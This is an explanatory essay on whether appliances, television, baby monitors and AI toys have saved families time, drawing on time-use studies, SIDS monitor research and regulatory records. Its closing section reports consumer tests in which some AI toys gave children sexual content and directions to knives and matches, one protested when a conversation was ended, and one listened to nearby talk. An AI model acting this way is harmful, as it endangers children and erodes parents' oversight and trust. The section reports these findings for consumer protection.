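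A better test is to compare households with and without appliances. The sociologists Michael Bittman, James Rice and Judy Wajcman did this with Australian data from 1997 and, as Ramey reports, found no link between owning appliances and spending less time on housework. At least five of the researchers who ran the American studies of the 1920s and 1930s had noticed the same thing about electricity and plumbing. These comparisons could miss a real saving of time, because families with more laundry have more reason to buy a dryer. A large family with a dryer may spend as much time on laundry as a smaller family without one.

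Cardia tried to get around this problem with census data on more than 3,000 American counties between 1940 and 1950. In that decade the share of homes with a refrigerator rose from 44% to 80%, and the share with their own bath or shower, a sign of modern plumbing, rose from 59% to 72%. Women might have bought these things because they had started earning, so Cardia used other features of each county, such as how many homes already had a radio and how urban it had been in 1930, to predict the spread of refrigerators and plumbing. Women's employment rose more where plumbing spread faster. Refrigerators made no difference except in the South.

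Cardia argues that families without a refrigerator could manage with an icebox, canned food and daily milk deliveries, but families without plumbing had to carry water. Urban growth may explain some of the plumbing result, though, because growing cities laid water pipes and created office jobs for women.

There is stronger evidence from later decades that appliances helped women take jobs. Cardia cites a study by Coen-Pirani, León and Lugauer, who used household records from the 1960 and 1970 censuses and found that washing machines, dryers and freezers increased married women's employment. Another study, by Cavalcanti and Tavares, found that women's employment rose more in richer countries where appliance prices fell further between 1975 and 1999. Appliances probably helped some women take jobs after 1950, but they seem to be one cause among several. Cowan thinks they made it easier for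 a wife to hold a job and run a home without ruining her health, but that most women went out to work because they needed the money.

Paid work seems to have reduced women's hours at home much more than appliances did. A small survey in Rhode Island in 1935 found that married women with full-time jobs spent 25 hours a week on home production. In the national survey of 1965, employed women who were or had been married spent 28.9 hours. Thirty years of new appliances had not reduced this group's hours, but in both periods they did far less at home than full-time housewives. Some had fewer children or more help, which would account for part of the difference. The rest of the difference suggests that much of a housewife's week was work a family could do without if her time was needed elsewhere.

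Lower-income countries would be a good place to look for clearer evidence, since many homes there got a washing machine much later. Adamopoulou and colleagues report that 36% of households in Brazil and 64% in Mexico owned one in 2005, compared with 82% in the United States. They also say households in poorer countries spend more time cooking and cleaning because appliances have spread more slowly. But poorer countries also differ from rich ones in many other ways, including family size and access to piped water, so comparing national averages cannot show how much time the machines save. If Cardia is right about American counties, piped water might help women in poorer countries more than any appliance.

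### How the work was cut, shifted and raised

Vaccines and antibiotics, which few people think of as household technology, may have cut housework the most. Nursing the sick used to be among the most demanding parts of a mother's work. Measles could mean a month of caring for a child in bed, and pneumonia could mean six months. Invention & Technology credits vaccines and antibiotics with removing most of this work and making it far less dangerous for a mother to be away at a job all day. No diary study measured the hours saved. Unlike a washing machine, a vaccine removes the need for the work, and parents of a healthy child have little reason to do more nursing. Similarly, an AI assistant that made a school form unnecessary would be more likely to save time than one that made forms quicker to fill in.

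Cars shifted work from paid employees to mothers. Grocers, bakers and icemen had delivered to the door, and doctors had visited patients at home. Once most families had a car, these businesses could save money by having customers come to them. One time-use researcher estimated in 1974 that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in stores, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. No family could have prevented this by not buying a car, because other organizations had changed what they expected of families. Schools and clinics could also expect more of families if they came to assume that every parent had an AI assistant to handle messages and paperwork.

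Childcare is the part of family work that grew. In American diaries from 1965 to 2012, both mothers and fathers spent more time caring for children while women's housework fell steeply, according to The Society Pages. *Time for the family* (Gershuny, 1997) reports that British parents' childcare time doubled between 1961 and 1995, and that mothers with full-time jobs in 1995 spent more time on childcare than mothers without jobs had in 1961. Appliances may have contributed by freeing time, but smaller families and rising expectations of parents would also have contributed. AI tutors and companions are therefore arriving in a part of family work where parents have lately chosen to spend more time.

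## Did television free parents' time?

Between 1949 and 1955, the share of Americans with a television at home rose from 8% to 82% among high school graduates and from 4% to 66% among people who had not finished high school, according to *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2007). In small surveys from those years, the typical elementary-school child watched two to nearly four hours a day. Washing machines had taken over a chore, but television could affect childcare itself, because a child who is watching stays in one place and asks for little.

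A mother in Denver explained television's appeal in a focus group: "If he is watching TV, I can get other things done." While the child watches, an adult nearby can cook, shower or answer email. An hour of primary childcare, such as playing with the child, becomes an hour of secondary childcare, in which the adult does something else but remains responsible for the child. Another Denver mother, who showered and dressed while her children watched, liked television because it "keeps them in my sight line."

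Parents were often already doing secondary childcare, or minding a child while doing something else, during the hour the child watched television. In that case, a cartoon lets a parent make dinner with fewer interruptions. A time diary would show no change unless dinner took less time to make. Television can also prevent messes that parents would have to clean up. One mother said that when the television was off, her son put cleaning product all over his sister's bedspread.

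### What parents use television for

*The Media Family* (Rideout and Hamel, 2006), a study for the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organization, combined eight focus groups of mothers with a telephone survey of 1,051 parents of children aged 6 months to 6 years. On a typical day, 83% of the children used a screen, for just under two hours on average. Rideout and Hamel concluded that many parents valued screens mainly for practical reasons, such as uninterrupted time for chores, peace and quiet, or a chance to watch their own programs. Some mothers preferred DVDs to television because DVDs lasted longer. One mother, who had just lost her job, put on *Finding Nemo*, handed out chicken strips and gave herself an hour and a half to recover.

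In surveys, parents give babysitting a smaller role. In *Zero to Six* (Rideout, Vandewater and Wartella, 2003), 45% of parents said they were very or somewhat likely to use television to occupy their child when they had something important to finish. Zimmerman, Christakis and Meltzoff (2007) surveyed 1,009 parents in Minnesota and Washington state for *Television and DVD/Video Viewing in Children Younger Than 2 Years*. Among parents whose children watched, 29% said their most important reason for allowing it was that the programs taught the child something or were good for the child's brain, 23% that the child enjoyed them, and 21% that they themselves needed time to get things done.

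Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that parents may prefer to give the more respectable reason. However, they argue that single parents and parents of several children most need a babysitter, yet their children were no more likely to watch. This is weak evidence because siblings can keep each other busy without a screen, and only about 5% of the children lived with one parent. Also, among children who watched educational programs, those with one parent at home watched about 42 minutes a day more than those with two.

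How much time television frees also depends on whether the parent watches with the child. In Rideout and Hamel's survey, 68% of parents whose child had watched television said they were in the room and watching too, all or most of the time. Parents who watch may get some rest, but they can't make dinner at the same time. Several mothers in the focus groups said they tried to avoid watching with their children, so the survey figure may be too high, or it may include parents who folded laundry while a cartoon was on. One boy told his mother he was lonely and wanted her to watch with him, and she went in occasionally.

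In a few cases television seems to have replaced active care completely. A mother in Columbus, Ohio, said her daughter had learned her letters from *Sesame Street*, so she had not had to teach them at all. Most of the mothers thought their children would still learn what they needed without screens, but that they themselves would feel more pressure to teach them.

In *Understanding Children's Television Exposure From a Life Logistics Perspective*, Beyens and Eggermont tested whether young children watch more television when their mothers work longer hours, as might be expected if television stands in for a parent's time. They surveyed 404 Belgian mothers of children aged 1 to 4 twice, six months apart. On average, the mothers did 29 hours of paid work a week and the children watched just under six hours of television. In a simple comparison, the children of mothers who worked longer hours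 watched less. Daycare may explain part of this, since a child who is there all day has fewer hours at home with the television.

Beyens and Eggermont then used a statistical model to separate two opposing influences of mothers' working hours on children's viewing. Mothers who worked longer hours felt more rushed with their children, those who felt rushed had lower well-being, and children whose mothers had lower well-being later watched more. But among mothers who felt equally rushed, longer hours went with slightly better well-being, which in turn predicted less viewing. Both influences are tiny. By the model's estimates, an extra 12 or 13 hours of paid work a week goes with about four more minutes of television a week through time pressure and about five fewer through better well-being. Feeling rushed did not predict more viewing unless the mother's well-being also suffered.

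The study also found no measurable relation between children's viewing at the first survey and their mothers' well-being six months later. This rough evidence gives no sign that television brought mothers large or lasting relief, but a few quiet half hours a week could still have made an evening easier without changing a mother's general mood.

### What viewing replaces

An hour of television saves a parent time only if the parent would otherwise have been busy with the child. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe a 1959 study of two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. Where television was available, first graders averaged about 100 minutes of viewing a day. Compared with children in the other town, they spent 35 fewer minutes listening to the radio, 33 fewer playing, 20 fewer reading and watching movies, and 13 fewer sleeping. These reductions add up to almost exactly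 the time they spent watching. Little of that time would have needed a parent's active help, except perhaps some of the reading and play.

Television may even have lengthened some parents' days. In Boston in 1950 and 1951, the psychologist Eleanor Maccoby matched children with and without television by age, sex and social class. Those with television went to bed almost half an hour later, so their parents would have had to look after them for longer. But both studies mainly concern school-age children. Toddlers need much more active care, so television could have saved their parents more time.

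Vandewater, Bickham and Lee (2006) later studied diaries of everything children aged 12 and under did on one weekday and one weekend day. The University of Texas at Austin reported that children who watched more television spent less time with their parents and siblings and less time in creative play, but no less time reading or playing outdoors. The link with family time was strongest at ages 9 to 12. The researchers were concerned about what children might be missing, but a tired parent could see time away from the children as a rest.

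Audio recordings of younger children suggest the same thing. Dimitri Christakis and colleagues had 329 children aged 2 months to 4 years wear recorders on random days. HealthDay reports that the children heard fewer adult words and had fewer exchanges with adults while a television was on. Some of those adults were presumably doing other tasks, while others may have been watching their own programs.

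Not all diary studies found this kind of trade-off. In *How Young Children Spend Their Time*, Huston, Wright and colleagues (1999) followed children for three years, starting at age 2 or 4. As children spent more time on educational activities and with other people, they watched less entertainment television. But time spent playing rose along with entertainment viewing, and time spent watching educational programs was unrelated to other activities. Huston and colleagues concluded that television's effect depends on the program, the competing activity and the child's surroundings, and that it does not simply displace other activities. In *Zero to Six*, Rideout and colleagues found no sign of displacement under age 4. Among children aged 4 to 6, those who watched at least two hours a day spent 30 fewer minutes playing outside and eight fewer minutes reading.

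None of these comparisons can show that television caused the difference. A child whose mother works on Saturday may watch more television because she is out. A dangerous street or a cold climate could also keep a child indoors watching television. The results also depend on which differences between families a researcher adjusts for. When Gentzkow and Shapiro compared the test scores of students who watched more and less television in 1965, adjusting for race and parents' education but not for wealth made television appear to raise scores. Adjusting for wealth but not for family background made it appear to lower them.

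### What broadcasting history adds

To get around this problem, Gentzkow and Shapiro used a freeze on new television licenses. The Federal Communications Commission stopped licensing new stations in September 1948 because neighboring stations were interfering with each other, and did not resume until April 1952. Some cities therefore got television years before others, for reasons that had little to do with how families there raised children.

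Gentzkow and Shapiro combined these dates with the test scores of more than 300,000 students who were in grades 6, 9 and 12 in 1965. Students in all three grades had grown up with television in cities that got it early. In cities that got it in 1954, the sixth graders had television for much of their early childhood, but the twelfth graders had none before they turned 6. If early viewing harmed learning, younger students should have scored worse relative to older ones in the late cities than in the early cities.

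Each extra year of television before school raised average scores by an estimated 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The data rule out a drop of more than about 0.03 standard deviations a year. The effect differed between households, as the table shows.

| Group of students | Estimated effect of one year of preschool television on average test scores, in standard deviations |
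|---|---|
| All students | +0.02 |
| Mother did not finish high school | +0.04 |
| Mother finished high school | +0.01 |
| Non-white students | More than +0.05 |
| White students | Less than +0.01 |
| Background predicts little reading by parents (10th percentile) | +0.09 |
| Background predicts much reading by parents (90th percentile) | Negative, but not clearly different from zero |

Gentzkow and Shapiro attribute the pattern to what television replaced. A child who watches a comedy instead of listening to a parent read probably loses something, but a child who would have heard little conversation, or little English, may pick up new words from the same program. The estimates for individual groups are imprecise and come from 1950s programs, but the difference in television's estimated effect between children whose parents probably read to them a lot and those whose parents probably read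 to them little is statistically significant.

*Sesame Street*, which began in November 1969, provides a second test. It was designed to prepare disadvantaged children for school, and it mostly aired on public stations. Many of these stations used ultra-high frequency (UHF) channels, which had a shorter range and which many television sets could not receive. Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, estimate that about 83% of people could receive the show in counties with strong reception and 55% in the rest. They used census data to compare children who were young enough to watch it before starting school with slightly older children in the same counties.

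A 30-point increase in coverage, roughly the difference between weak and strong reception, raised the share of children in the right school grade for their age by 3.2 percentage points. About 20% of the children were behind, so this would reduce their number by 16%. The gain for boys was 3.8 points. In a simpler comparison, the gain was 1.5 to 2 points overall and about 3 points in counties where more adults had not finished high school. The published version, Kearney and Levine's *Early Childhood Education by Television*, also finds that boys gained most, but its estimates of effects on later education and earnings are too imprecise to show whether the gains lasted.

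Kearney and Levine measured whether children could receive *Sesame Street*, not whether they watched it, but an experiment from the time supports their result. Educational Testing Service gave randomly chosen low-income families in two cities the equipment to receive the show and encouraged their children to watch. Those children's vocabulary test scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations relative to those of children in the other families.

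Few young children had much formal teaching that television could replace. In 1970, 9% of 3-year-olds and 19% of 4-year-olds went to preschool. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019), Kearney warned against replacing preschool with educational television, because children get much more from preschool than letters and numbers.

How much time television could save parents also depended on what it replaced. Television seems to have helped children most in homes where parents probably read to them least, but those parents also had the least reading time to save. In a home where a parent read for an hour every evening, a program could free the whole hour, though the child might be worse off. Young children also spend much of the day amusing themselves. In *Screen Time Is More than Just the Screen*, a 2026 study, caregivers estimated that their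 infants played alone for about five and a half hours a day and used screens directly for about 2 hours 20 minutes. When a video replaces play the child would have done alone, it gives the parent little or no extra time.

### No direct measure of parents' hours

None of these studies measured how television changed the hours parents spent on care or housework. The broadcasting studies measured children's test scores and progress through school, the diary studies recorded children's days, and the surveys recorded parents' reported reasons and habits. Mothers' accounts are good evidence that television let them do other things, but they cannot show whether total hours of family care work fell.

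The ideal study would have compared parents' time diaries in cities with and without television, but by 1960 the places that got television late had mostly caught up in ownership, and the first national American diary survey didn't take place until 1965. Parents' time in primary childcare then rose for decades, while nearly every home had a set. It might have risen even more without television, so the trend doesn't show whether television freed parents' time. Television most likely let parents do housework, paid work or nothing at all during hours when they were still responsible for a child.

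### The work of managing screens

Television also gave parents new tasks. Mothers in Rideout and Hamel's focus groups checked which programs were suitable, waited until the children were asleep to watch their own shows, and answered awkward questions raised by commercials. One had to stop watching the hospital drama *ER* because her daughter tried to perform CPR on her younger brother. Some said they monitored the set more closely than their husbands did, and one complained that her husband watched violent programs with their son in the room. Keeping track of all this is cognitive labor that can continue when the television is off.

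Many parents also felt guilty about not spending more time with their children, and some were uneasy at how relieved they felt that a program was teaching the alphabet for them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Parents say they need a break*, educational programs greatly eased this guilt. That may be another reason parents in surveys put learning ahead of babysitting.

The American Academy of Pediatrics gave parents a standard to meet when it advised no television before age 2 and no more than two hours a day after that. Vandewater said that researchers at the time knew nothing about how much time infants and toddlers spent in front of screens. A later study by Vandewater and colleagues found that only 32% of children aged 0 to 2 met the recommendation, compared with 56% of those aged 3 to 4 and 70% of those aged 5 to 6, according to *Digital childhood*, a summary by the environmental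 education association NAAEE. In Rideout and Hamel's survey, only 15% of parents said their pediatrician had ever discussed their child's media use with them.

Like earlier advice about germs, the limits on television asked parents to do more at home for their children's health, since somebody has to occupy a toddler who is not allowed to watch. The evidence for the limits was much weaker than the evidence for washing hands. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that their results cast doubt on a single limit for all young children, because the effect of an hour of television depends on what the child would otherwise be doing.

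Computers required closer supervision than television. "If they're on the Internet, I have to be right there with them," a mother in Irvine, California, told the Kaiser researchers, adding that she did not always have the time. Another said that if she left her son alone on a children's website for a minute, he would click on every advertisement. Both could leave a child with a children's television channel and know roughly what would come next. Tablets hold a child's attention as television does, but they can require the same supervision that these mothers disliked about the internet, and AI toys could require it too.

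Many young children now have such a device of their own. Common Sense Media's *The 2025 Common Sense Census* (2025) found that 40% of American children have a tablet by age 2 and nearly one in four have a cellphone by age 8. Children aged 8 and under spend about two and a half hours a day on screens, much the same as in 2020, but they spend 65% more time on games and less on traditional television, according to Common Sense Media's *Digital Childhood Starts at Age Two* (2025). *New data*, from the newsletter Techno Sapiens, reports that children in lower-income households average 3 hours 48 minutes a day, nearly twice as much as those in higher-income households.

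Parents still struggle to keep to their own limits. In a survey reported in Lurie Children's *Screen Time Statistics Reveal How Parents Use Screens as Babysitters*, parents of children up to 13 thought nine hours of screen time a week was ideal but said their children got 21. The article also cites the Academy's advice of at most one hour a day for children aged 2 to 5, which is stricter than its old limit for that age. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 42% of parents of children aged 12 and under think they could manage screen time better. A father interviewed for Michigan Public's *Tablets for tots?* (2025) wondered whether he relied on devices too much and admitted that he sometimes turned to them first when he had other things to do.

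## Did baby monitors reduce the work of watching a child?

In 1938 the Zenith Radio Corporation began selling the Radio Nurse, the first electronic baby monitor. Zenith's president, Eugene McDonald, was worried about his infant daughter's safety after the kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's son. He built a system of microphones and receivers, then passed the idea to his engineers. Their version had a transmitter, the Guardian Ear, placed near the child and a Bakelite receiver for the parent. Unlike television, which helps a parent by keeping the child in one place, a monitor lets the parent leave the room.

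Zenith made the Radio Nurse for only a few years. Later baby monitors added pictures, then body sensors, and most recently software that checks video for breathing movements.

| Device | What a parent can stop doing | What the parent starts doing |
|---|---|---|
| Audio monitor | Staying within earshot | Listening to a receiver |
| Video monitor | Going to the room to look | Watching a screen |
| Wearable sensor or mattress pad | Checking that the baby is breathing | Fitting the sensor and answering alarms |
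| Camera that uses AI | Attaching a sensor to the baby | Keeping the camera in place and answering alerts |

A parent using any of these devices is still responsible for the child. A father who can hear the baby from the garden can weed, but he can't go to the store.

### Monitors meant to prevent sudden death

Monitors that track a baby's breathing and heartbeat became popular in American homes in the early 1970s, according to the Italian guidelines *Apparent Life-Threatening Events (ALTE)*. Parents hoped they would prevent sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the death of a baby under a year old that remains unexplained after an autopsy. Babies at higher risk sometimes had pauses in breathing (apnea) or a slowed heartbeat (bradycardia), and researchers assumed an alarm would let someone interrupt these events in time. The National Institutes of Health recommended monitors for high-risk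 babies in 1986, and by 2001 about 200,000 premature babies a year went home with one, according to HealthDay's *Value of Home Infant Monitors Questioned*.

The clearest test of the assumption was the Collaborative Home Infant Monitoring Evaluation (CHIME), reported by Ramanathan, Corwin and colleagues in *Cardiorespiratory events recorded on home monitors* (2001). The study followed 1,079 babies from five American medical centers through their first six months. Of the babies, 306 were healthy and born at full term. The others were premature, had a sibling who had died of SIDS, or had already had a frightening episode. Parents were to use the monitor whenever the baby was asleep or out of sight.

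In 718,358 hours of monitoring, the researchers recorded 6,993 events serious enough to set off a conventional alarm. These occurred in 41% of the babies and were common even among the healthy ones. On average, there was one event every 103 hours, or about one every 13 nights for a baby monitored eight hours a night.

Only 653 of the events, in 116 babies, were extreme. Full-term babies in the high-risk groups were no more likely to have one than healthy babies. Premature babies were more likely to have one, but only until about three weeks after their due date, whereas SIDS is most common between two and six months. Ramanathan and colleagues concluded that the extreme events probably do not lead directly to SIDS. Conventional monitors would also have missed many of them, because a baby with a blocked airway keeps trying to breathe and the monitor registers the effort as breathing.

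CHIME did not test whether monitors save lives, a point its funder, NICHD, stressed in *Study Raises Questions About Relationship Between SIDS & Events Detected by Home Monitors* (2001). Six of the babies died, two of them from diagnosed SIDS, and none was on the monitor at the time. This is little evidence that monitors protect babies, because the recordings average less than four hours a day per baby over the six months, and both SIDS deaths could easily have fallen in the other hours by chance.

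An older study also suggests that monitoring babies with apnea could prevent very few deaths. The review *Home Cardiorespiratory Monitoring in Infants at Risk for Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* describes a group of 180,017 infants, of whom 503 died of SIDS. Only five of those 503 had previously been confirmed to have apnea.

Safer sleep practices did far more than monitors to protect babies. The American SIDS death rate fell by about 71% from 1983 to 2012, a period that includes the campaign to put babies to sleep on their backs. The advice reduced the danger without giving parents anything extra to watch, and laying a baby on its back takes no longer than laying it on its front.

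The American Academy of Pediatrics now tells parents not to use home monitors to reduce the risk of SIDS. In the Academy's policy statement, *Sleep-Related Infant Deaths*, Moon, Carlin and Hand (2022) give this advice their highest grade for strength of evidence. They accept that consumer monitors may bring peace of mind and see no medical reason to forbid them, but they worry that parents who own one will become complacent about safe sleep.

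They also recommend that babies sleep in their parents' room for at least the first six months, which may cut the risk of SIDS by as much as half. Audio and video monitors make it easier to put a baby to sleep in another room. In *Mothers discourses on baby monitors*, Michoud, Locke and del Río Carral (2025) analyzed 43 posts about using monitors from the British parenting site Mumsnet. In one post, a mother put her 4-month-old to bed upstairs and watched television downstairs, where she could see him clearly on the monitor. She had read that he shouldn't be alone before six months and asked what other parents did. Michoud and colleagues suggest that parents may take the advice to mean only that a baby should be supervised while asleep, which a camera seems to make possible.

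### Owlet and the regulator

The best-known consumer sensor is Owlet's Smart Sock, which uses light to measure a baby's pulse and blood oxygen. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been telling Owlet since 2016 that the sock was a medical device. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2021) objected that Owlet was selling it without authorization and quoted advertising that it "Tells you when Baby needs you." Owlet stopped selling the sock in November 2021 (Kindelan, 2021, *Owlet stops selling baby-monitoring smart socks after FDA warning*).

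In November 2023 the FDA authorized a successor, the Dream Sock, for sale without a prescription. It had earlier cleared a prescription version, BabySat, for babies with medical conditions, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. The Dream Sock is for healthy babies aged 1 to 18 months, and its alarm sounds if the pulse goes below 50 or above 220 beats a minute or blood oxygen falls below 80%. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Owlet Dream Sock* states that the sock does not detect or reduce SIDS and is no substitute for adult supervision. A parent who buys it for reassurance therefore still has to watch the baby.

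The FDA accepted in its *Closeout Letter* (2024) that Owlet appeared to have fixed the violations. In January 2026, Owlet's Dream Sock was still the only FDA-cleared smart wearable for infants on the American market, according to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026). Dozens of other companies sell monitors that they claim measure vital signs. In *Do Not Use Unauthorized Infant Devices for Monitoring Vital Signs* (2025), the FDA warned parents against any it has not authorized, including mattress sensors and wall-mounted cameras. Nanit announced in *When you find yourself checking on baby just one more time* that Britain has registered its camera system, which tracks breathing motion, as a medical device.

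Independent tests of these sensors are few and small. NEJM Journal Watch describes one in which researchers compared an early Owlet sock and a rival, Baby Vida, with a hospital-grade monitor on 30 hospitalized babies. The Owlet correctly identified 88.8% of low-oxygen readings, according to MassDevice, a trade publication. But it showed a normal level at least once in 5 of the 12 babies whose oxygen fell too low. Baby Vida detected none of 14 low-oxygen events and showed a slow pulse in 14 babies whose pulse was normal.

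The FDA relied partly on a hospital study of 66 newborns to evaluate the Dream Sock. The sock's specificity, the share of normal cases in which it correctly stayed silent, was 99.86% for low oxygen and 100% for slow pulse. The FDA's summary doesn't give a figure for how many real drops in oxygen the sock caught. *The Accuracy of a Commercial Wearable Neonatal Home‐Monitoring Device*, which reviews earlier tests, reports that clinical data are limited for most wearable monitors on sale.

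### Why most alarms are false

When a danger is very rare, even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms. Let d be the share of nights on which a baby is in real danger, s the share of those dangers the monitor catches, and f the share of safe nights on which it gives a false alarm. Then:

chance that an alarm is real = s × d ÷ [s × d + f × (1 − d)]

About 3,500 American babies a year die suddenly in their sleep, or roughly one in 1,000. Suppose 1,000 families use a monitor every night for a year, a baby's life is in danger on one of those 365,000 nights, and the monitor detects nine in ten such emergencies.

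| Share of safe nights with a false alarm | False alarms a year, all 1,000 families | False alarms a year per family | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 511 | 0.5 | 1 in 570 |
| 1% | 3,650 | 3.7 | 1 in 4,100 |
| 10% | 36,500 | 36.5 | 1 in 41,000 |

The first row uses the Dream Sock's specificity for low oxygen as if it were a nightly rate. The FDA's figure comes from hospital monitoring, so families at home could get many more false alarms than the row shows. The example also assumes, in the monitor's favor, that it can detect whatever causes these deaths, and the CHIME results give reason to doubt this.

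A monitor can create little work even if nearly all its alarms are false. A family gets up for nothing once in two years in the first row and about every ten days in the last. Older home monitors needed more attention. Hunt, Hufford and colleagues (1996), in *Home documented monitoring of cardiorespiratory pattern and oxygen saturation in healthy infants*, monitored 88 healthy babies overnight and found that every alarm was false. Loose leads caused 83% of the alarms, and the monitor had misread the baby's breathing or heartbeat in the rest.

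Monitors are much more useful when the danger is common. Suppose a child with epilepsy has a seizure one night a week, and an alarm detects nine in ten seizures and goes off falsely on 1% of the other nights. Then 15 of every 16 alarms are for real seizures.

### Parents' sleep and worry

Owlet, which makes the Dream Sock, reports that 96% of parents say it gives them greater peace of mind and 94% report better sleep since using it. The figures have no comparison group, and babies tend to sleep for longer stretches as they grow, so many parents would have reported better sleep after a few months even without the sock.

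Monitors probably do give parents some relief. One pregnant woman on Mumsnet, whose family had lost a baby to cot death, knew that a motion-sensing mat would not prevent it but expected to sleep a little better with one. She ruled out a video monitor because she would "sit watching it constant." In *‘No one's ever said anything about sleep’*, a study of mothers of children with epilepsy, one mother was glad that her monitors meant she would not miss a seizure, but she complained of "loads of false alarms," and the alerts disrupted her sleep.

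Other parents sleep worse and worry more. On Mumsnet, the mother of a 3-month-old wrote that a sensor pad went off several times a night. The baby, who slept in the parents' room, was breathing normally every time. The mother half wished she had never bought the pad, but she didn't dare stop using it in case one of the alarms was real. Christopher Bonafide, a pediatrician at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, argues that there is no evidence of medical benefit from consumer monitors to offset this kind of worry.

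Mumsnet posts can't show how common either experience is, since parents whose monitor works well have less reason to ask for advice. A fair test would be to give monitors to a random half of a group of new parents and compare the two halves' sleep and anxiety.

### Being on call

Being on call at night is work, like other supervision, but much lighter than walking up and down with a crying baby. A monitor can lighten it further, because a parent who can hear the baby from the kitchen doesn't have to sit on the stairs or keep going up to look.

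A monitor can also lengthen the time parents spend on call. Another mother on Mumsnet and her husband kept theirs on all night for their 16-month-old, who slept in his own room. Most nights it woke them when he babbled to himself before going back to sleep. Without it, they might have slept through. She asked other parents at what age they had stopped using one. Once a family owns a monitor, a parent might have to justify turning it off, especially if something then goes wrong. Michoud and colleagues found that the posts presented constant watching as part of being a good mother. Standards rose, as they did with laundry, and alerts about a child's conversations with a chatbot could have a similar effect.

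Some parents have good reason to feel a duty to keep listening. *‘I Didn't Even Associate the Two Together at All’* quotes a parent of a child with epilepsy who had a camera and an alarm running but still said, "We never properly switch off!" That child may have a seizure on any night, and the equipment may be the only thing that makes sleeping in another room possible.

Monitors also need upkeep. Parents have to move the Dream Sock to the other foot every eight hours and check the skin for irritation. In November 2026 Owlet warned customers that a child had died after becoming entangled in a loose camera cable (ABC News, *Baby monitor company Owlet shares warning for parents after child's death*, 2026). In the warning, which did not cover the sock, the company asked owners of three camera models to order and install new cable guards and to keep exposed cables at least three feet from the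 crib.

None of these studies timed parents with and without a monitor, so they don't show whether monitors have cut or raised the hours of care. The American Time Use Survey doesn't show this either, because its count of secondary childcare leaves out the hours after the children are asleep, when most parents turn the monitor on. To answer the question, a study would have to record how often parents went to check on the baby, how often the monitor woke them, and how many hours they kept listening after the child no longer needed it.

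## Do AI companions and toys reduce the need for supervision?

In November 2026, Amazon's American site listed more than 50 AI toys at prices from $29 to $499, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Most are plush animals or small robots with a chatbot inside, and some have a camera. Sellers described some as learning toys or an alternative to screen time, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026). That would appeal to a parent who wants the child busy but feels guilty about television. How much time the toy saves that parent depends on how closely someone has to watch the child while it is on.

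### How the toys work

When a child speaks, the toy records the sound and sends it over the internet. Software turns the speech into text. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing, produces a reply that a synthetic voice reads aloud. The toy's maker tells the model, for example, to play a friendly panda and avoid certain subjects, and may add a filter that blocks unsuitable replies. Some toys also store details from earlier conversations, such as the name of the child's dog. Parents usually control the settings through an app, which may also show transcripts or send alerts. Smart speakers and chatbot apps can run on the same kind of model.

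Many toy companies pay to use a model that another company built for adults. Da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, found more than 20 toys that ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT. PIRG's researchers built their own teddy bear chatbots in 15 minutes. ChatGPT's terms require users to be at least 13, so the safety of a toy for a 4-year-old depends on the instructions and filters its maker has added.

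*Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), a study of how children interact with AI toys, gives the example of an earlier talking toy, Mattel's Hello Barbie, which recognized speech but could handle only a narrow set of tasks. The newer toys can talk about almost anything. A parent who has seen a cartoon episode knows what is in it, but no parent can preview a chatbot's replies, because they depend on what the child says.

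An AI toy may also hold a child's attention longer than a cartoon would, because it answers the child, can ask its own questions and can adjust to the child's interests. That could give a parent a longer break, but it could also make the toy harder to put away. In PIRG's earlier tests, the Miko 3, a robot for children aged 5 to 10, protested when researchers ended a conversation. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that it did so less often in 2026.

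### How closely parents watch

Many children already use AI unsupervised. In *AI and Parenting*, an April 2026 survey of 1,004 American parents by Lurie Children's, 34% said their children used AI tools, toys or chatbots. Of those parents, 28% had no rules or limits, and 55% said their child used AI unsupervised, which is about 19% of all the parents surveyed.

This doesn't mean AI freed those parents from supervising. Children in these families began using AI at an average age of 10. Their most common tools were chatbots (68%) and voice assistants (58%), and a ten-year-old looking up a fact would rarely have needed an adult in the room anyway. Some parents may also leave children alone with AI because they are short of time, whether or not they trust it. In the same survey, 96% of parents thought parents should set rules or limits on children's AI use, so many of those without rules probably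 believe they should have some. If they acted on this, they would spend more time checking.

Parents often don't know whether their teenagers use chatbots, and so whether there is anything to supervise. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 pairs of American teenagers and parents for Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. Among the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did, and 28% were not sure. Forty-two percent of parents had never talked with their teenager about chatbots.

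Sixteen percent of the teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation, and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice, which most parents (58%) would not be OK with. A parent who wants to prevent this has to find out that it is happening, then have a conversation that might be awkward. Since teenagers already need little supervision, a chatbot saves their parents almost none and may give them something new to worry about.

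### What product tests found

A parent can safely stop listening only if the toy stays safe through a long conversation. PIRG first tested AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Three of the toys told researchers where to find things like plastic bags, matches and knives, according to TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?*. PIRG tested seven toys the next year, and the table gives results for six of them, from the accounts by Daily Voice and Giella.

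| Toy | What PIRG found in 2026 |
|---|---|
| GoLabs AI Panda | Gave sexually explicit answers, a ten-point list of places to find knives, and steps for lighting a match |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Gave sexually explicit answers for the second year, and suggested where to find bleach, batteries and knives |
| FoloToy Kumma | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, after failing badly in 2025 |
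| Miko 3 | Protested less when a conversation ended, and had a chatbot that parents could turn off |
| Curio Grok | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
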